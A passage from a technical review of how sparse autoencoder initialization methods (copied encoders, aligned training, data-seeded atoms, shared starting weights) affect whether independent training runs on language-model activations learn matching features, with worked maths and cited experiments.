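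$$\Delta a = 2\eta\, z\, e, \qquad \Delta w = 2\eta\,(a\cdot e)\,x, \qquad\text{where } a\cdot e = a\cdot x - z.$$

No other latent receives a gradient from this input.

The activation $z$ is about 0.13 regardless of how the encoder was drawn, because the latent that fires has the best aligned of 4,096 random encoder vectors. The best coefficient for its atom is $a\cdot x$, which is exactly what $z$ equals if the encoder is a copy of the decoder ($w=a$). Firing then reduces the squared error from 1 to $1-0.13^2\approx 0.983$. The remaining error $e$ satisfies $a\cdot e=0$, so the encoder vector doesn't move.

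If the encoder is initialized independently of the decoder, the cosine between the encoder vector $w$ and the decoder atom $a$ is about $0\pm0.036$, and so is the cosine between $a$ and the input $x$. The SAE then adds 0.13 of an atom unrelated to the input, which raises the squared error on average to $1+0.13^2\approx 1.017$. Because the dot product of $a$ with the error $e$ is about $-0.13$, training pushes the encoder vector away from the input that made the latent fire. The push would reverse only if $a\cdot x$ exceeded the largest of 4,096 independent cosines, which has a probability of 1 in 4,097.

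| | Copied encoder | Independent encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of encoder vector with own atom | 1 | 0 ± 0.036 |
| Coefficient of the latent that fires | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Best coefficient for its atom | 0.13 | 0 ± 0.036 |
| Squared error (1 without firing) | 0.983 | 1.017 on average |
| First move of the encoder vector | none | away from the input |
| First move of the atom | toward the nearest input direction | toward an unrelated direction |

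In both cases an atom moves toward $x$ by nearly the same amount. With a copied encoder, it is the atom that was already closest to $x$, whereas with an independent encoder, it is the atom of the latent whose encoder vector was closest to $x$, and that atom is usually nearly perpendicular to $x$ before it moves.

The effect over later steps is less certain. After the step, a latent with an independent encoder fires less readily on similar inputs, and it may die if it stops firing before its atom has aligned with the inputs its encoder selects. If it keeps firing, its atom should drift toward those inputs, so the encoder's random draw would matter more than the atom's for what the latent learns. With a copied encoder, a single draw per latent determines both the initial encoder and the initial atom.

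Copying makes a similar difference when more latents are active. By a rough calculation for $k=20$, the first reconstruction leaves a squared error of about 0.83 with copying and 1.22 without. The average push on an active encoder vector is away from the input in both cases, but about a fifth as strong with copying. If the encoder vectors are much shorter, the error is almost equal to $x$, so copied encoder vectors move toward the input, while independent ones are about equally likely to move toward it or away from it.

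The calculation may explain why Gao and colleagues found that scaling the encoder was slightly harmful only when they had not initialized it as the decoder's transpose. In that case, a longer encoder vector enlarges a coefficient that is unrelated to the atom's usefulness.

The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* offers a similar explanation for latents that fired extremely rarely in wide L1 SAEs. The team hypothesized that these latents never learned a useful atom direction, so the gradient pushed their activation down whenever they fired. Their atoms looked random, but their encoder vectors were nearly parallel to one another, and the common direction was the same across seeds. Anthropic traced that direction to the bias subtracted before encoding. Comparing encoder vectors between runs would therefore make these latents look reproducible even though they had learned nothing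 useful, while comparing atoms would show only chance similarity.

### Why copying does not by itself bring runs together

Copying makes the encoder and decoder agree within a run. Each run still draws its own decoder, so at the first step the atoms and encoder vectors of two runs are no closer than chance, with or without copying. If the runs start with the same decoder, copying also gives them the same encoder, but their initial agreement comes from the shared decoder.

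Transpose initialization can also be combined with any way of choosing the starting directions. For example, in *Training SAEs*, a set of practical notes, Stevens recommends building one matrix partly from data points and making the other its transpose.

Any effect on agreement between independent starts must therefore come through training, most obviously through fewer dead latents. If 90% of latents died in each run and their atoms stayed at independent random positions, at most 10% could have a counterpart in the other run. With 7% dead, the limit would be 93%. Actual agreement can be lower. Lim and colleagues used both the copied encoder and the auxiliary loss, yet at $k=256$ most of their latents died and most of the survivors failed to match.

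Keeping surplus latents alive could even lower the share of live latents that match between runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty, which penalises the squared size of the weights, to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m. At $k=40$, the penalty cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The share of live latents found in another run, under a strict rule comparing both encoder vectors and atoms, rose from below 2% to about 35%. The number of shared latents also rose, from at most about 330 to roughly 600, so the higher share wasn't only due to having fewer live latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the penalty's benefit came from finding a suitable dictionary size.

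Copying might also increase agreement between runs by speeding up early learning. Runs agree more after longer training, so an encoder that gives useful coefficients from the first step could have the same effect as training on more tokens. Gao and colleagues measured lower reconstruction error with copying, which is consistent with this, but no study here compares agreement at successive checkpoints with and without copying.

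Copying the decoder into the encoder could also reduce agreement between runs, because it makes a latent's random starting direction immediately useful, which may keep the latent near it. Gao and colleagues point out that with infinitely many latents, their TopK SAE is already optimal before any training. Its atoms would then depend only on the random draw, not on the data. No real SAE is close to this limit, but it shows that a better starting reconstruction does not necessarily bring an SAE closer to features that other runs would find. I would not guess from these arguments alone whether copying raises or lowers agreement overall.

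### The nearest thing to a direct test

We found no experiment that changes only the encoder's initialization and measures agreement between runs. The closest is a small test by Jedryszek and Crook on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained L1 SAEs with 1,568 latents from three seeds. One version had independent encoders and unconstrained atoms, and the other had encoders copied from the decoder and atoms held to length one. The results without a weight penalty were as follows.

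| | Independent encoder, free atom length | Copied encoder, unit atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Average nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Atoms with a cosine above 0.7 | 3.6% | 48.3% |
| Latents shared under the strict rule | 0.0% | 1.7% |

These cosines ignore sign, and chance alone would give an average of about 0.13. The increase in matching atoms is large, but copying was combined with holding atoms to unit length, which closes the loophole in the L1 penalty described earlier and could affect training a good deal on its own. With an L2 weight penalty added, the average cosine was lower for the copied version (0.39 against 0.51), although more of its atoms passed 0.7. The test doesn't isolate the effect of copying, and applying its result from digit images to language models would be risky.

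Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder is not enough to produce high agreement. Lim and colleagues and Jedryszek and Crook both did this for TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70m. Lim and colleagues matched 64% of atoms at $k=64$, while Jedryszek and Crook, without their weight penalty, matched fewer than 10% at every $k$ from 40 to 320. The dictionaries differed in width (8,192 against 16,384 latents), and other training settings may have differed too.

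It is less clear whether the other seed studies started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Paulo and Belrose trained with EleutherAI's `sae` library, so the answer depends on the default in the version they used. Whether Gerasimov and colleagues or Song and colleagues did so is also unconfirmed. The overlap that Lim and colleagues report between independently started runs already includes any effect of this initialization, and the other studies' figures may too, so none of them can be used to show how much runs agree without it.

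### How trained encoders drift from the transpose

A copied encoder has a good reason to move away from the decoder once latents begin to represent similar features. Take two atoms, $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(0.8,0.6)$, in a ReLU SAE with zero biases. If the encoder vectors equal the atoms, the input $a_1$ produces coefficients of 1 and 0.8, and the output is $(1.64,0.48)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The encoder vectors

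$$w_1=(1,-\tfrac43), \qquad w_2=(0,\tfrac53)$$

avoid this. Each gives a coefficient of 1 for its own atom and 0 for the other. But each now has a cosine of only 0.6 with its own atom.

Tied weights rule out this solution, which may help explain a result in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, tying the weights throughout training reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction. An encoder that only starts as the decoder's transpose can still make the correction later in training.

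Trained SAEs do show large departures from the transpose. Brzozowski and Chung computed an alignment score for each latent, the inner product $w_i\cdot a_i$, in public SAEs for Pythia-70m, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The scores clustered near 1 and near 0. Low scores are evidence of drift only if the encoder began aligned. The Gemma SAE's encoder probably did, because the SAE came from SAEBench, a benchmark suite whose default implementation starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, according to Jedryszek and Crook. In the other two SAEs, some latents may never have been aligned.

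The MNIST test also suggests that the copied encoders moved away from the atoms during training. If they had stayed equal, matching by encoder and matching by atom would have given the same pairs. Instead, 48% of atoms had a close counterpart, but fewer than 2% of latents passed the strict rule. Some of this gap could come from several atoms sharing one nearest neighbour, which the strict rule doesn't allow. But a gap this large would be hard to explain if the encoder vectors had barely moved.

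Encoder vectors and atoms can become aligned during training even when the encoder doesn't start as a copy of the decoder. In MNIST runs with independent encoders, an L2 weight penalty produced a small group of latents whose encoder vectors and atoms pointed in similar directions. Training can also undo the alignment that copying creates.

### Holding encoder and decoder in alignment throughout training

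*Aligned Training* goes further than a copied start by fixing every alignment score at 1 for the whole run. In place of the encoder vector $w$, the method trains a free vector $v$ and computes

$$w = v + \frac{1-v\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

Multiplying both sides by $a$ gives $w\cdot a=1$ for any $v$. The optimiser changes $v$ and $a$ rather than $w$, so the condition holds after every step.

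This condition is much looser than tying the weights. Both encoder vectors in the two-atom example satisfy it, even though their cosine is 0.6. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the condition leaves each encoder vector with 2,303 degrees of freedom.

Brzozowski and Chung trained their main SAEs on 50 million tokens. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of latents were dead, and the constraint reduced this to nearly zero. They measured agreement by nearest-neighbour cosine between pairs of TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and $k=20$. The aligned runs were closer to each other throughout training than the standard runs were, and the gap opened early and then widened. They plot this result but state no final values in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other studies.

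They attribute the improvement to removing a rotational freedom between encoder and decoder. That explanation seems too strong for a condition that removes only one of 2,304 degrees of freedom, though that one may be unusually important because it determines how strongly a latent responds to its own atom. In a separate SAE, latents with higher alignment scores were more likely to have a close counterpart in a larger dictionary (a correlation of 0.65). This correlation doesn't show that forcing alignment creates counterparts, because latents that represent real features might become aligned during training.

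Aligned runs could agree more after 50 million tokens because they learn faster, even if longer training would bring other runs just as close together. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues classed as either stable or unstable in their Pythia-70m runs, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Brzozowski and Chung repeated their reconstruction and dead-latent tests at 500 million tokens but report no seed comparison at that length.

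The result is evidence about a constraint, not about how the encoder is initialized. The constraint acts on every update, whereas a copied encoder can drift as soon as training begins. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the early gap shows more than an effect of initialization, but a better start would also produce an early gap. The widening of the gap is more persuasive, though a gap caused by a better start could also widen for a while. Their method also changes the start, since every alignment score is 1 before the first step. If the standard runs began with independent encoders, the comparison combines the effects of the better start and the constraint.

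Separating the effect of copying the decoder at initialization from the effect of keeping the encoder aligned with it would take three sets of runs on the same data. The encoder would start independent of the decoder in the first set, start as its transpose in the second, and stay aligned with it throughout training in the third. All three sets would need the same atom-length rule, the same treatment of dead latents, and enough training for agreement to level off. The difference in agreement between the first two sets would show the effect of copying, which nobody has yet measured.

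## Decoder atoms taken from data samples or cluster centroids

Data seeding initializes the decoder atoms from samples or cluster centroids of activations like those the SAE will train on, so the atoms already point toward regions where activations lie. Runs that start this way might reach the same features more often than runs that start with random atoms. But most tests of data seeding have measured dead latents, reconstruction error or training speed, not agreement between runs.

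Each run can use its own data samples or cluster centroids, or all runs can share one set. A shared set gives every run the same starting dictionary, so only separate sets can test whether initializing from data makes independent runs agree.

### Samples, singular vectors and centroids

The simplest method uses individual activations as atoms. For an SAE with $m$ latents, Stevens gives these steps:

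1. Pick $m$ activations at random from the training data.
2. Subtract the mean activation $\mu$ from each one.
3. Blend each result with a random Kaiming vector $r$ to get $w = p\,(x-\mu) + (1-p)\,r$.
4. Use the blended vectors as encoder vectors, and set the decoder to the encoder's transpose.

According to Stevens, Anthropic suggests $p=0.8$ for SAEs but 0.4 for one type of crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers of a model at once. Stevens concludes that no single value suits every case.

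The effect of $p$ depends on the lengths of the two vectors. Stevens also scales activations to an average length of $\sqrt d$, which is about 28 in 768 dimensions, whereas a Kaiming vector of that dimension has a length of about 1.4. Blending them directly at $p=0.8$ would leave the atom almost exactly parallel to the data point. If both vectors have the same length, the cosine between the atom and its data point is 0.97 at $p=0.8$ and 0.55 at $p=0.4$. Corresponding atoms in two runs that used the same data points but separate noise would then start with cosines of about 0.94 and 0.31 at those values of $p$.

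A singular value decomposition (SVD) of a sample gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. These singular vectors can serve as initial atoms, but a 768-dimensional space has only 768 of them, so the rest of a 4,096-atom dictionary has to be initialized another way. The singular vectors are also unlikely to be features, because features in superposition don't have to be perpendicular.

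K-means clustering instead groups the activations, and the mean of each group, called its centroid, becomes an atom. The algorithm starts from $m$ centres, often chosen from the data, and assigns each activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its activations and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Brzozowski and Chung computed 4,096 centroids from 500,000 activations of Pythia-160M, or about 122 activations per centroid.

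*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that k-means minimises the reconstruction error of an autoencoder that must represent each input by a single atom with a coefficient of one. An SAE relaxes this constraint by combining several atoms with variable coefficients. Centroids are therefore a natural but coarse starting point for the decoder atoms. Each centroid has to approximate whole activations, while an SAE atom only has to supply one part of them, so a centroid may well represent a common combination of features rather than a single feature.

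### Starting inside the subspace the activations occupy

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, take only a subspace from the data. Their method, Active Subspace Initialization, works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from a batch of activations and compute the SVD.
2. Keep the $d_{\text{init}}$ directions with the most variation, as the columns of a matrix $V$.
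3. Draw a random decoder and project every atom onto those directions, replacing $a$ with $VV^\top a$.
4. Copy the decoder into the encoder.

No atom comes from a particular data point. The data determine the subspace, and the random draw determines where each atom points within it.

The method targets attention outputs, the vectors that attention layers add to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found that these have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Random atoms therefore point partly in directions along which the activations barely vary. On the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents and $k=50$, an average of 16,144 latents (49%) died in standard TopK runs, compared with 55 with the auxiliary loss and 4 with the subspace initialization. All three versions copied the decoder into the encoder, so copying alone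 did not keep latents alive on these activations.

The method helped very little on the residual stream, and at an earlier layer 5,308 latents still died. Projecting onto a random subspace made training worse. With a million latents, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%, but they also needed an optimiser that updates a latent only when it fires. The method also helped little when training began with many active latents and reduced the number later, because the atoms drifted out of the subspace in the meantime.

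OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)* documentation page now recommends this initialization for low-rank activations and suggests a subspace with about half the dimensions. Wang and colleagues used 768 of 4,096 dimensions and found that anything from 256 to 2,048 worked.

For agreement between runs, starting the atoms in a subspace is nearly the same as starting them at random. With 32,768 random atoms, confining them to 768 of 4,096 dimensions raises the typical nearest-neighbour cosine between two runs from about 0.06 to 0.15, still far below 0.7. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained 15 SAEs with different seeds for each of three methods, including theirs. They compared dead latents and reconstruction but did not report how well the dictionaries agreed, which those 45 SAEs would be enough to measure.

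### Resetting dead latents during training

Data can also enter the dictionary after training has begun. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues took latents that had stopped firing, pointed them toward inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly, and continued training. Each new atom starts where the dictionary has a gap, whereas a random replacement would probably be useless again.

A badly reconstructed input may contain several features that the dictionary is missing, so an atom reset to that input can start as a mixture of them. If many latents are reset at once, several may also start from inputs that contain the same missing feature and then compete for it. Picking inputs from different clusters would reduce this duplication.

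Resets complicate comparisons between runs. Which latents die and which inputs the SAE reconstructs badly both depend on what the run has learned so far. Two runs with the same starting weights could receive different new atoms if anything else differed between them. But if both runs miss the same features, resets could increase their agreement. None of the studies discussed here measures which effect is larger.

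### An early test on synthetic data

An informal study from 2023 compared four SAE initializations on synthetic data: Xavier weights, orthogonal weights, singular vectors of a random sample, and raw samples. The study compressed 256, 512 or 1,024 known features into 128 dimensions and gave the SAE one latent per feature. It measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest atom.

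Runs initialized with raw samples started at about 0.65, while those initialized with orthogonal weights started below 0.30, roughly what random directions would give. However, the raw-sample runs took longer to reach 0.99. The author suspected that the last part of training depends on rare features, which are either missing from a sample or obscured by common ones.

To test this, the author tried to extract rare features before training, by looking for outliers or by clustering the data and subtracting centroids from samples. With 512 features, the best setting of the clustering method reached 0.99 about 10% sooner than orthogonal weights. But the results were erratic, and the author warned against reading much into them. For example, outlier detection beat orthogonal weights when rare features supplied 10% or 20% of the starting atoms, but not at 15%. The study used only synthetic data,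 completed all its tests at only two of the three sizes, and explored few training settings.

The study compared each run's atoms with the true features, not with another run's atoms. But if two dictionaries each contain an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the same feature, those two atoms have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to each other. Runs that reached 0.99 would therefore have agreed closely however they were initialized. In this toy setting, initialization seems to have affected how soon a run found the features more than which features it found. Real SAEs do not agree this closely across runs, so the result may not carry over to them.

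Of the author's two explanations, mixing is a bigger problem than absence from the sample for features as common as the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. Those latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and a feature that common would appear about seven times in a random sample of 4,096 tokens. A feature active on only 0.01% of tokens would have a 66% chance of being absent. If an activation is the sum of $k$ equally strong, perpendicular features, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt k$, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.22 for 20 and 0.125 for 64. The last figure is no better than the chance level of about 0.13 calculated earlier for random atoms. Real features differ in strength, so a sample will point more toward the strongest ones and even less toward the weak ones.

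### When a close start leads to the true dictionary

Theory gives a stronger reason to expect data seeding to help. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) proved that a simple training rule recovers the true dictionary, up to a small error, if it starts close enough to it. Two runs that started close enough, but at different points, would end up with nearly the same atoms, and their agreement would come from the data rather than from a shared start.

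Suppose each activation is $x=A^*z^*$, where the columns of $A^*$ are the true atoms and $z^*$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries, each of size at least $C$. The training rule repeats two steps:

$$z=\mathrm{threshold}_{C/2}(A^\top x), \qquad A \leftarrow A+\eta\,\mathrm{mean}\big[(x-Az)\,\mathrm{sgn}(z)^\top\big].$$

The threshold sets entries smaller than $C/2$ to zero, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the signs of the rest. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, as in an SAE with tied weights.

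The proof relies on finding the right active atoms. If every column of $A$ is close to its true atom, then an active atom gives a large inner product with $x$ and an inactive one gives a small one. The threshold therefore almost always selects the correct set. With that set known, the average update moves each atom $a_i$ almost straight toward the true atom $a_i^*$. After $t$ steps, the expected squared error satisfies

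$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_i^{(t)}-a_i^*\rVert^2 \le (1-\tau)^t\,\lVert a_i^{(0)}-a_i^*\rVert^2 + O(k/d),$$

where $\tau$ is between 0 and ½. The first term shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The second is a floor caused by interference from other atoms, and a modified rule makes it negligible.

However, this guarantee requires each initial atom to lie within a small constant times $1/\log d$ of its true counterpart. Even if that constant were one, the cosine between them would have to be at least about 0.99 for $d=768$. The 2023 toy study began at a cosine of 0.65 with raw samples and stopped training at 0.99, about where the guarantee would start to apply.

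Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013) prove a related theorem that requires an even closer start in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*. The method they analyse alternates between finding sparse coefficients and refitting the atoms. Every starting atom must lie within $1/(2592k^2)$ of a true one, or about one millionth for $k=20$. The constants in the proof also imply that $d$ must exceed 2.5 billion even when $k=1$. No current language model meets the theorem's conditions as written, though constants like these are often far larger than a method needs in practice.

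SAE activations also fit the data model poorly. The table compares the main assumptions made by Arora and colleagues with the properties of SAEs trained on language models.

| Assumption | Language-model SAEs |
|---|---|
| All atoms are active about equally often | Some latents fire far more often than others |
| Any two atoms are active together about as often as chance predicts | Related features probably occur together |
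| Nonzero coefficients average zero | Coefficients are almost never negative |
| Atoms are nearly perpendicular | Dictionaries contain clusters of similar atoms |
| At most about $\sqrt d/\log d$ atoms are active (roughly 4 for $d=768$) | TopK SAEs often use 20 to 64 |
| The number of atoms is a modest multiple of $d$ | Often 5 to 40 times $d$ |

The right-hand column describes trained SAEs, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. A close start may still succeed when these assumptions are violated, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The sparsity limit may be more than a weakness of the proof, since Arora and colleagues remark that methods of this kind don't seem to work much beyond it even in experiments.

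### Getting close enough

The theorems leave the problem of finding a close start in the first place. Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, propose one solution:

1. Link two samples if the absolute value of their inner product is above a threshold.
2. For each linked pair, collect all samples linked to both.
3. Split this group into pairs and keep it only if more than 61 in 64 of those pairs are linked, which suggests that its samples share one atom.
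4. Take the group's leading singular vector as an estimate of that atom, unless it is close to an earlier estimate.

With this method, a sample that uses three atoms can belong to three groups, while k-means puts it in only one. The singular vector also picks out what the samples in a group have in common, whereas a centroid averages everything in them.

The guarantee again requires very sparse data. One condition limits $k$ to a small constant times $(m/1536)^{1/3}$. This cube root is 1.4 for 4,096 atoms and about 22 for 16 million.

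Arora and colleagues pick two samples $u$ and $v$ and weight other samples $x$ by $(x\cdot u)(x\cdot v)$. If $u$ and $v$ share exactly one atom, samples containing that atom get large weights, and the leading singular vector of the weighted data has nearly the same direction as that atom. Repeating this over many pairs gives an estimate of every atom.

Neither method simply fills the decoder with samples or k-means centroids. Arora and colleagues say that starting from samples often works but that they don't know how to analyse it. *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (2022) describes the tailored starts as difficult to implement at very large scale and says no practical implementation was known. It also reports that a simple warm-up procedure worked about as well.

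Convergence proofs that don't assume a start close to the true dictionary are hard to get right. Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, originally claimed convergence from random initialization, then issued an erratum that added an assumption about the initialization. Chen and colleagues' theorem does cover random weights, but only under other strict conditions. Theory therefore makes it plausible that good data-derived initializations could lead independent runs to similar dictionaries, but it doesn't show that the initializations used for SAEs are good enough.

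### Separate draws and shared sets

Papers can use "initialized from data" to mean either that each run drew its own samples or that all runs shared one set.

None of the studies discussed here gives each run its own data-seeded dictionary and measures agreement between the runs. Brzozowski and Chung compared SAEs that started from centroids, but all their runs used the same set. Wang and colleagues drew new random atoms for each run, but within a subspace that probably hardly changed between runs. When they repeated the SVD on five samples of 10 million tokens, the effective rank was about 2,523 each time, with a standard deviation of only 0.4.

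Independent runs that each apply k-means to the same data can still start from different atoms, because the centroids also depend on the initial centres. For example, k-means with two clusters can converge to different solutions on the four points $(\pm1,\pm\tfrac12)$. If it starts from the two upper points, it separates left from right, with centroids at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. If it starts from the two left-hand points, it separates top from bottom, with centroids at $(0,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,-\tfrac12)$ and four times the squared error. When these centroids are used as atoms, each atom from one solution is perpendicular to both atoms from the other, so the Hungarian distance between the two sets is 1.

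Running k-means on a different 500,000 activations would also give different centroids, even if the algorithm chose its initial centres in the same way. The centroids are identical only when both the sample and the seed are fixed. A test with independent starts should therefore change both, and compare the dictionaries before and after training.

Comparing runs before training matters because independent data-seeded initializations may already agree more than random ones. Since the runs share no random choices, this agreement would be evidence about how the activations cluster, but not about what SAE training finds. Only a further drop in the distance between runs would show that they converged during training.

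I expect separate draws to help most with common, strong features, which any reasonable sample contains, and least with rare ones. But they could also make agreement worse if latents stay close to their starting samples, because different samples would then leave lasting differences between the runs, as different random weights can.

### How a non-zero mean inflates cosine scores

Even the agreement between runs at initialization can be misleading if the activations have a large mean. Samples and centroids of uncentred data all contain that mean, so they point partly in the same direction. Brzozowski and Chung measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of centroids within one set, before and after subtracting the mean.

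| Activations | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 0.362 | 0.002 |
| DinoV2 (an image model) | 0.298 | −0.001 |

To see how this affects a comparison between runs, write two uncentred atoms as $a=\mu+u$ and $b=\mu+v$. Assume that $u$ and $v$ both have length $\rho$ and are perpendicular to the mean $\mu$. Then

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\rho^2\cos(u,v)}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\rho^2}=o+(1-o)\cos(u,v), \qquad o=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\rho^2}.$$

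The offset $o$ is the cosine that two atoms have when their centred parts are unrelated. On Pythia, centred cosines average almost zero, so $o\approx0.362$. An uncentred cosine of 0.70 then corresponds to a centred cosine of

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{0.70-0.362}{1-0.362}\approx0.53.$$

A pair of atoms 58 degrees apart after centring would therefore pass a threshold meant to allow at most 46 degrees. The same formula gives the following scores.

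| Centred cosine | Uncentred, Pythia | Uncentred, DinoV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The effect is much larger for atoms that have little in common than for close matches. On uncentred Pythia data, the chance level of 0.13 would appear as 0.44.

These figures apply to atoms that still contain the mean, as uncentred samples and centroids do at the start, but training can move atoms away from it. Random atoms start nearly perpendicular to the mean, so they have no such offset, although training could add one. Comparing uncentred data-seeded runs with random runs by raw cosine therefore favours the data-seeded runs, at least early in training.

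The mean can also affect which latents die. Without centring, a latent's response is $w\cdot x=w\cdot\mu+w\cdot(x-\mu)$, and the first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, the latent never fires. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, and traces the difference to activation outliers that produce a large mean. Stevens's recipe centres the samples used as atoms but starts the bias subtracted from the inputs at zero, so if the mean is large, latents pointing away from it could begin dead.

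Centring removes the centroids' common offset but doesn't spread their directions evenly. If half the centroids pointed in one direction and half in the opposite direction, their average pairwise cosine would be almost zero, yet every centroid would have many near-perfect matches. The centred averages of 0.002 and −0.001 therefore don't rule out other directions that many centroids share and that raise nearest-neighbour scores. Measuring nearest-neighbour cosines between two independently drawn sets of centred centroids, before any training, would show how much similarity remains.

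## Starting every run from the same weights

Two runs that start from identical weights agree perfectly before training. Training can preserve that agreement or reduce it, so high agreement at the end may be partly or wholly left over from the start. A loss of agreement is easier to interpret, because only training can have caused it. If the runs start from independent weights instead, disagreement at the end may be left over from the start, and agreement is easier to interpret.

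### What a shared start fixes

Two runs that start from the same weights begin with their latents in the same order. Latent 17 in run A has the same initial encoder vector, bias and atom as latent 17 in run B, so comparing the two directly makes sense, at least early in training. A shared start also makes the runs more likely to end in the same minimum of the SAE loss, which has many, than if they had started far apart.

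If two runs start from the same weights and nothing else differs, the second repeats the first, apart from numerical nondeterminism in the hardware. An experiment with a shared start therefore has to change something else. The mildest change is the data order, since both runs still train on the same activations. A new sample of activations is a slightly harder test. Using activations from another layer is a much bigger change, because the best atoms for that layer may be different even if training works perfectly.

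Changing only the order of the training data could still matter a good deal. Latents compete for features, so a few early batches could plausibly determine which latent learns a feature, or whether one latent learns a blend of two.

Two runs with the same seed can still start from different weights. The seed fixes a stream of random numbers, and the program determines how those numbers fill the weight matrices. Two SAEs of different widths may therefore share no starting atoms, even with the same seed. If a program samples its data before initializing its weights, a change in the data can also change the starting weights.

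### A model of how memory of the start fades

A simple model illustrates what a shared start hides, though it does not describe a real SAE. Along a single direction in weight space, the loss is quadratic with curvature $\lambda$ and a minimum at $w^*$. Training pulls the weight $w$ toward $w^*$ at a rate proportional to $\lambda$. Because each batch is only a sample of the data, training also adds random noise to $w$ with variance $q$ per unit of time.

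Now compare two runs. The lowest point is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one weight from the other. The difference shrinks at rate $\lambda$, and its square at rate $2\lambda$. If each run draws its starting weight independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference begins at $2\sigma^2$. The kicks of the two runs add $2q$ per unit of time, which the shrinkage balances once the squared difference reaches $q/\lambda$. The expected squared distance at time $t$ is therefore

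$$D_{\text{independent}}(t) = 2\sigma^2 e^{-2\lambda t} + \frac{q}{\lambda}\big(1-e^{-2\lambda t}\big), \qquad D_{\text{shared}}(t) = \frac{q}{\lambda}\big(1-e^{-2\lambda t}\big).$$

Both curves approach the same level, one from above and the other from zero. The gap between them is $2\sigma^2e^{-2\lambda t}$, the part of the initial difference that training has not yet removed.

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $q=0.002$, a steep direction ($\lambda=1$) and a flat one ($\lambda=0.01$) give the following distances.

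| Direction | Time | Independent starts | Shared start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1 | 0.272 | 0.002 | 0.271 |
| Steep | 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Flat | 1 | 1.964 | 0.004 | 1.960 |
| Flat | 10 | 1.674 | 0.036 | 1.637 |
| Flat | 100 | 0.444 | 0.173 | 0.271 |

By time 10, starting the runs together makes no difference along the steep direction. Along the flat direction, the shared-start runs look almost identical, with a distance of 0.036, but runs with independent starts have barely approached each other. A shared start raises agreement most in directions where the loss constrains the weights weakly, so we can learn very little about the data from the close agreement between the shared-start runs.

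Real SAEs probably have many such directions. Removing unstable latents from the GPT-2 SAEs hardly affected the reconstruction, so the loss may be fairly flat around their atoms. Where a group of latents can rotate within a plane without changing the loss, as in the earlier four-latent example, the curvature along that rotation is zero and training never removes the effect of the initial weights in that direction.

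Data order also matters in this model, because two runs that see the same batches in the same order receive the same kicks, which cancel out in the difference between the runs. The starting weights and the data order can each be the same or different, which gives four cases.

| | Same data order | Different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared start | No difference | Noise |
| Independent starts | Memory of the start | Memory of the start plus noise |

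An experiment can measure memory alone by comparing the two cases in the right-hand column, or by using independent starts with a shared data order. The second option relies on the kicks cancelling, and they cancel exactly only in a model this simple. In an SAE, the same batch moves two dictionaries differently when their weights differ.

The model also has only one minimum, so the effect of the starting weights eventually disappears in any direction with some curvature. This does not fit the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, whose unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Such a plateau would require perfectly flat directions, directions too flat for even 10 billion tokens to be enough, or separate minima that trap runs permanently. All three can contribute to a gap between shared and independent starts.

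### A baseline for atoms that start together

For independent starts, the chance level is the cosine between random directions. Shared starts need a different baseline, which depends on how far the atoms have moved. Let $s$ be a starting atom, and let $a$ and $b$ be the atoms it becomes in the two runs, with cosines $c_A$ and $c_B$ to $s$. Split each final atom into a part along $s$ and a part perpendicular to it, in the directions $u$ and $v$. Then

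$$\cos(a,b) = c_A c_B + \sqrt{1-c_A^2}\,\sqrt{1-c_B^2}\,\cos(u,v).$$

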